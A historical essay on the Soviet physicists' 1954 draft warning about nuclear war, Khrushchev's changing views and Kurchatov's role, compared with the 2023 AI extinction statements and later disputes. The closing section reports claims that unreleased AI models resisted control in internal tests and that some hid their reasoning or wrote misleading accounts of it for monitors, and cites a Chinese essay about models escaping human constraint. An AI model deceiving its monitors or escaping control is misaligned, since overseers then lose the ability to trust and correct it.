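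Craig and Radchenko also connect the article with Khrushchev's famous remark that he "couldn't sleep for several days" until he became convinced that "we could never possibly use these weapons", but the connection is doubtful. In the fuller version that the Egyptian journalist Mohamed Heikal published, Khrushchev said this happened when he became First Secretary and learned the facts about nuclear power. He took that post in September 1953, six months before the scientists wrote their article. If he remembered correctly, he already knew the essential point when he attacked Malenkov for making it.

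The documents from 1955 suggest a slower change. In March Khrushchev told the Indonesian ambassador that a war could not be fought with bombs alone and still needed people. In May he said that war had been "merely postponed". Before the Geneva summit in July, Soviet officials deleted from a memorandum the idea that nuclear war would devastate the Soviet Union too. But in December, when the Presidium discussed a possible treaty with the United States, it kept a statement that the new weapons put the people of all countries in similar danger.

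Between July and December the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in the megaton range. The report on the test of 22 November described almost complete destruction within 5 kilometres and visible effects 300 to 400 kilometres away, although the designers had reduced the bomb's power by at least 500 kilotons to limit the damage. Craig and Radchenko argue that this test both excited and horrified the leaders. The timing supports them, since the leaders accepted the new wording within a month of the explosion but some twenty months after receiving the article.

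Smirnov and Zubok infer from an earlier exchange at Geneva that "the physicists' warnings had reached their target". Eisenhower told Georgy Zhukov, by then the Soviet defence minister, that even scientists did not know what would happen if 200 hydrogen bombs exploded within a month and conditions favoured the spread of the dust. Zhukov replied that if the United States attacked with 300 to 400 bombs and the Soviet Union responded on the same scale, "one can imagine what would happen to the atmosphere".

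The article may have shaped Zhukov's view, but he did not need it to reach that view. In September 1954 he had supervised an exercise at Totskoye, in the southern Urals, in which an aircraft dropped an atomic bomb and 44,000 soldiers then fought a mock battle at the site. Eisenhower was also the first to bring up the dust.

Holloway discusses the draft in his book *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). Smirnov and Zubok draw on it for Molotov's demand that communists talk about destroying the bourgeoisie instead of the human race. But Holloway's later essay explains the leaders' fear of nuclear war without mentioning the article. He compares Malenkov's speech with similar alarm in Washington and London. On 9 March 1954, three days before the speech, Winston Churchill wrote to Eisenhower that four or five of the latest bombs would obliterate several million people in London. Churchill had been reading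 about the American test of 1952.

According to Holloway, the danger became "common knowledge" among the leaders in the mid-1950s, in the technical sense that they all knew it, all knew that the others knew it, and so on. At a dinner in Geneva, Eisenhower told the Soviet leaders that prevailing winds would make a major war fatal to the whole Northern Hemisphere. Khrushchev recalled going home encouraged, because he realised that his enemies probably feared him as much as he feared them.

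This account also makes sense of the argument about blackmail. A leader who privately dreads war may still give in to threats, or prepare to strike first, if he thinks his opponent is less afraid. Mutual fear restrains both sides better when each can see it in the other. Khrushchev could learn from the article how dangerous the bombs were, but because it stayed locked in the Central Committee's files, Eisenhower could not learn from it that Khrushchev knew. Publishing it might have helped Eisenhower see this a year before Geneva, though Western readers might have taken it for propaganda.

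Khrushchev announced the new doctrine of peaceful coexistence at the party congress in February 1956, but his reasoning differed from Malenkov's. He said that war was no longer inevitable because the socialist countries had become strong enough to stop the imperialists from starting one. This argument was compatible with the eventual victory of socialism and gave people a reason to keep working for it, so it avoided the charges that he and Molotov had made against Malenkov. It also relied on Soviet bombs to keep the peace, whereas the four scientists had asked for a complete ban on such weapons. Any influence Kurchatov and his colleagues had on the doctrine may have come more from the bombs they built than from their article.

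### Kurchatov and the test moratorium

Smirnov and Zubok give the weapons designers, and above all Kurchatov, a "critical role" in teaching the Soviet leaders about nuclear danger. Their claim is better supported for the later 1950s than for 1954. Kurchatov suggested Sakharov's study of radioactive carbon, then asked him for a second, more popular article on atmospheric tests. He discussed the articles with Khrushchev twice and brought back a few small changes. Khrushchev approved the revised versions at the end of June 1958, and Soviet magazines published the popular one abroad in the major languages, which was very similar to what Malyshev had wanted in 1954.

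But the articles did not cause that year's test moratorium. Khrushchev had announced it on 31 March, three months before he approved them. He may have heard Sakharov's results from Kurchatov before then, as the research had begun in early 1957. He also had a simpler motive, which was to embarrass Washington. The United States was about to start a series of tests, while the Soviet Union had just finished one and lost little by stopping.

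Khrushchev decided to resume testing that autumn. According to Sakharov's memoirs, Kurchatov flew to Yalta, where Khrushchev was on holiday, and tried unsuccessfully to talk him out of it. The scientists' warnings had appeared in print when they supported a decision Khrushchev had already made, but they did not stop him from reversing it.

Smirnov and Zubok also see a plea in Kurchatov's last speech to the Supreme Soviet, which he gave in January 1960, three weeks before he died. He declared his "deep faith and firm knowledge" that the Soviet people and government would use atomic science for the good of mankind. He may have meant this as a plea, but Soviet scientists routinely said such things in public.

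### Threats and larger bombs

Kurchatov remained scientific director of the nuclear project until his death, and the project built the megaton-range bomb of 1955 under his leadership, so the four scientists' warning did not slow their own work. He may still have been sincere in 1954, because someone who believes that a nuclear war would kill everyone may also believe that his country needs the bomb to prevent one. Mikoyan, another member of the Presidium, gave the official version of this view in an election speech of his own in March 1954, when he called Soviet hydrogen bombs a means of deterring aggressors.

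Fear of nuclear war did not stop Khrushchev from threatening it either. On 13 January 1956 he and Kliment Voroshilov, the formal head of state, received a delegation from the Iranian parliament. Voroshilov told the visitors that, with the new weapons, "we'll all die in a few generations". Khrushchev also spoke of the dangers of war, but in the same conversation he asked whether Iranians would like to "catch several hydrogen bombs", because their government had joined a British-led military pact.

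In November 1956, after Britain, France and Israel had invaded Egypt to regain control of the Suez Canal, Moscow hinted in letters to London and Paris at an attack with modern weapons. Craig and Radchenko write that the invasion failed for reasons unrelated to the threat. Khrushchev believed the threat had worked, which encouraged him to make more. In October 1961, twenty months after Kurchatov's death, the Soviet Union tested a 50-megaton bomb, which Craig and Radchenko see as Khrushchev's attempt to recover prestige after he had had to wall off West Berlin.

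Craig and Radchenko see no contradiction between these threats and a sincere horror of nuclear war. In their view, Khrushchev felt free to bluster because he was sure that no sane leader would start such a war. When one seemed close, as in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, he gave way. They argue that a leader's actions on the brink of war show what he really believes. Cuba is good evidence for this, since Khrushchev withdrew the missiles though doing so badly damaged his standing with Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader. But the theory is hard to disprove, because any threat that does not end in war can count as a bluff and any retreat as proof of conviction.

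Khrushchev told the Presidium more than once that the chance of a general war over Berlin was about 5 per cent. He took this risk to get Western troops out of West Berlin, although he softened his demands soon after making them. If he accepted the four scientists' claim that such a war could end all life on Earth, he was taking a one-in-twenty chance of a war that he thought could kill everyone. It seems more likely that he had come to dread nuclear war without ever fully accepting that nobody would survive it.

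## Comparison with the 2023 statements on extinction risk from AI

In 2023 many of the people building artificial intelligence warned that it could lead to human extinction. Their warning resembles the one in the 1954 draft, but writers on AI do not seem to have compared the two, and usually cite other physicists. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) quotes J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger* also treats him as the precedent. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* covers five cases, from the Manhattan Project to radio messages aimed at extraterrestrials, but not the Soviet draft.

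Torres's essay on the Bravo test comes closest, but it mentions neither Kurchatov nor Malenkov. Torres dates explicit fear of total human death to 1954. That is a little late, because Szilard had described on American radio in 1950 how to kill everyone. Torres ends by guessing that warnings about AI are exaggerated in the same way as the nuclear ones. Torres argues that killing everybody is hard because people live in Antarctica, in Siberia and on islands in the middle of the Pacific.

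The draft supports the historical half of this argument, since its claim that a hundred hydrogen bombs could end all life was badly wrong. The comparison between fallout and AI is weaker. Fallout thins out with distance and is not directed at survivors. Many AI researchers fear a system that pursues its own goals and could act against people wherever they live, so remoteness would offer less protection. Torres concedes that failed prophecies do not prove the next one false.

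### The two statements

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit working on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. The letter warned of "profound risks to society and humanity", including a loss of control over civilization. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signatories, among them Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, head of the AI company Stability AI. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the organisers did not want to stop all AI research or withdraw systems already on the market. The leading laboratories did not pause.

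The extinction statement followed on 30 May 2023. In 22 words, its signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the research behind modern AI, and the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Professors from Chinese universities also signed, but no leaders from Meta did.

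Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had not signed the March letter. The pause it called for would have interrupted their companies' main work, whereas calling extinction risk a priority did not commit them to any particular action. The statement's wording also left others free to decide what should follow from it. ControlAI's campaign page *Top AI experts say AI poses an extinction risk* cites the statement in support of prohibiting superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which the signatories had not asked for.

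### The authors and their interests

Both warnings came partly from people who were building the technology they feared. Malyshev wanted outsiders to sign the 1954 draft so that foreigners would not learn who made Soviet bombs. The Center for AI Safety, by contrast, publicized the signatories of its 2023 statement. It confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, and its press release listed the signatories' prizes, textbooks and positions. The statement was one sentence long and gave no argument, so it depended on the standing of the people who signed it.

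Critics replied that some of these people had a commercial interest in AI. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on the day of the release, asked why anyone who feared a technology so much would keep improving it. She quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who thought that talk of monsters distracted the public from the companies' actual practices, such as data theft and heavy energy use. McNamara (2024) is milder in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs. He finds AI experts more aligned with commercial interests than the nuclear scientists who worked on government programmes were.

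*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) answers that many signatories were independent of industry. That is a good reply to the idea that the statement was only marketing, but it doesn't settle what the executives' own motives were.

The Soviet physicists had no shares to protect, but they were not impartial, since they worked for a state that was arguing with Washington and their minister helped them write. Soviet diplomats had demanded a complete ban on atomic weapons for eight years, so the physicists risked little by calling for one, even though they were making the weapons. Their demand was therefore less brave than it looks next to the one in 2023. Their claim that nobody would survive an atomic war was more dangerous, because it contradicted the party's doctrine. The executives in 2023 risked much less, since they could say publicly that their product might kill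 everyone and still raise money to build it.

### Numbers, and who could check them

The draft attributed the danger to radioactive fallout from about a hundred hydrogen bombs, a figure specific enough for others to show that it was wrong. The 2023 statement gives no mechanism or figure. This let people sign it even if they disagreed about how AI might kill everyone or how likely that was, but it left critics with no calculation to test.

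AI researchers have no agreed method for estimating the risk of extinction from AI, as AI Impacts points out. The estimates it collected in 2023 ranged from about 1 per cent, given by two researchers who are self-described optimists, to near certainty, given by the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The median researcher in a survey put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5 to 10 per cent.

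Physicists have been better able to calculate this kind of risk. During the Second World War, some Manhattan Project scientists worried that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, and they calculated whether it could before the first test. According to the writer Pearl Buck, the physicist Arthur Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been above about three in a million. Hans Bethe later dismissed that figure because the calculations had shown that ignition was impossible. Secrecy kept the public out of this discussion, but other specialists inside the project could check the work.

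It is not known whether anyone checked the hundred-bomb figure. The three politicians who received it could not have checked it themselves. If Sergei Khrushchev's story is right, his father did ask for a second opinion, but from Kurchatov, who had co-written the warning. By contrast, when Szilard made his claim publicly in 1950, other physicists objected at once.

The Soviet physicists could cite an actual explosion. Kurchatov had also seen his own country's test. The physicist Anatoly Aleksandrov remembered him returning deeply depressed from the first hydrogen bomb tests, according to *Condensates in Quantum Chromodynamics*, a physics paper that opens with a memoir of Kurchatov. The 2023 signatories were worried about systems that did not yet exist. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, compared them to nuclear scientists "before the creation of the atomic bomb", which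 would make the late 1930s and early 1940s a closer match than 1954.

The contrast is smaller than it looks. The Castle Bravo test showed what one bomb's fallout could do, and the physicists erred in extrapolating from that to a hundred bombs.

### The public warning of 1955

The best-known public counterpart to the draft is the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, which the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented to the press in London on 9 July 1955, fifteen months after Malyshev sent his memorandum. Russell had made the argument in a BBC talk on 23 December 1954, to an audience that Torres puts at six or seven million. Encouraged by a letter from the physicist Max Born, he proposed a joint statement to Einstein. Russell received Einstein's letter agreeing to sign just after learning that Einstein had died. Nine others signed, including Joliot-Curie, whose similar words Molotov had called gibberish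 in January 1955.

Russell made the claim more cautious before the scientists signed it. On the radio he had said that a war with hydrogen bombs was "quite likely to put an end to the human race". In the manifesto this became "might possibly". He may have softened it to get eleven people to agree. The signatories also admitted that nobody knew how widely the deadly particles might spread, a question the Soviet draft answered with too much confidence.

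Russell did not think a ban would be enough either. The Festival de Poesía de Medellín's *A statement on nuclear weapons* reproduces his remarks to reporters. He said that a prohibition might reduce tension, but that governments would make and use the weapons in a great war whatever they had promised, and that the only hope was to avoid war altogether. This is a serious objection to the complete ban that Kurchatov and his colleagues wanted, and the printed extracts of their draft contain no answer to it.

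Because the manifesto was public, others could act on it. It called for a conference of scientists, and the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for one in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in July 1957. Skobeltsyn, who had avoided signing the manifesto, was one of three Soviet scientists who went. None of this stopped the arms race, and the Soviet Union tested its first megaton-range bomb four months after Russell's press conference. But scientists from both sides now had a regular place to meet. If the Presidium had printed the draft in April 1954, it would have appeared more than eight months before Russell's broadcast.

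In a short preface, the organisers of the 2023 extinction statement said they hoped to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the worst risks of AI seriously. Holloway uses the same term for the leaders' mutual fear of nuclear war by the time of the Geneva summit. In November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety for political leaders and AI experts, though the statement was only one of several reasons governments were taking up the issue.

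### Objections to the nuclear analogy

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that the two technologies differ more than they resemble each other. Governments built the bomb, but companies lead in AI. In 2023, companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models and governments produced two. Anyone can copy an openly released model, while reactors and centrifuges are hard to move across a border secretly. AI had not yet caused mass deaths, whereas Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what an atomic bomb does.

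The role of private companies is the most important difference from 1954. The handful of men in the Presidium who could suppress the scientists' article could also have stopped the Soviet bomb programme. Nobody had that kind of power over AI in 2023, so even a head of government fully convinced by the extinction statement would have had to deal with dozens of companies and several other countries.

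Klyman and Piliero are less convincing when they contrast AI with the "hard lines" between peaceful and military nuclear technology. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency, replies that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where the line lay, and that governments had to negotiate it. The 1954 draft is good evidence for her view. Its authors, who had spent years making bomb material, told their leaders that a power station could make it too. She also warns against simple analogies, but notes that the founders of the nuclear order found the future as uncertain as policymakers find AI today.

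McNamara reports a different complaint, that nuclear parallels distract governments from the new rules AI needs. He thinks some of these parallels are still useful, including the idea that one power can reduce tension by voluntarily taking a first step and pressing others to follow. Khrushchev's test moratorium of March 1958 was such a step, but it also shows how fragile these steps are, because he decided within months to resume testing.

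Hatz (2025) gives the most general defence of the analogy in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works. She finds that most uses of it do not need the technologies to be alike, because people can also learn from policies that failed or would not work for AI. One proposal she covers, "Chips for Peace", takes its name from Eisenhower's plan. It would share the benefits of AI widely while keeping essential inputs, such as advanced chips, from countries that stay outside the agreement. The four scientists' objection to the original plan, that sharing a technology for peaceful use can also spread the means to misuse it, applies here as well. The proposal's restrictions are meant to address this, but countries outside the agreement might see them as a way to preserve someone else's lead, which is how Moscow saw the American plan of 1946.

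Stanford FSI's *Today's AI Threat* suggests comparing AI to nuclear winter rather than nuclear war, because AI may cause harm through slow, uncertain disruption of the systems societies depend on. The draft gives this idea some support, since the physicists focused on fallout, while smoke may be the greater danger worldwide. Experts can therefore correctly warn that a technology threatens people far away but misjudge how it would harm them.

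### The warnings of November 2026

By late 2026 the argument also concerned existing systems. Goudarzi had written in 2023 that language models "aren't very good at innovating". In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, found with an unreleased version of the company's model Claude.

That month *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates spoke to Mills. They told her that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders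 thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. In their replies, neither company disputed that there was a problem. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back.

These employees are in some ways closer to Kurchatov and his co-authors than the 2023 signatories were. They work on systems that outsiders cannot examine, and they kept their names out of print. But they could talk to a reporter, and their worries became public during the debate, whereas the Soviet draft took forty years to come out. Mills's sources also made a narrower claim, about control and safe release, and did not calculate how many people might die.

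On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety led a campaign against the company, whose chief had signed the center's 2023 statement. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the organisers' charges, including that the company had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause and had lobbied to weaken safety bills. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Torres was one of them. Signatories did not have to believe that AI could cause extinction, because the text is about concentrated power and loss of control.

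A critic could have made much the same charge against Kurchatov, whose project tested a megaton-range bomb twenty months after he warned that such weapons could end life. He would probably have answered that the United States already had one. AI companies can say something similar about their rivals, but the argument is weaker for a company that is trying to be first.

Two days earlier, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, had published an essay by Qing Yuan on the global governance of AI. Qing Yuan wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that in an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in AI's abilities, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language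 on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post cautions that the essay may express only the journal's view and that the essay does not call for slowing down.

A ruling communist party had allowed its journal to print the kind of warning that the Soviet leadership kept out of the press in 1954. The difference may have more to do with doctrine than with openness. The idea of a war without survivors contradicted Soviet theory, whereas the idea that AI could be dangerous doesn't contradict Chinese doctrine. The warning also helps Beijing's case, since the essay goes on to call for international cooperation through the United Nations and a new AI organisation in Shanghai, and criticises countries that impose unilateral export controls. Moscow had used Sakharov's article in the same way in 1958.
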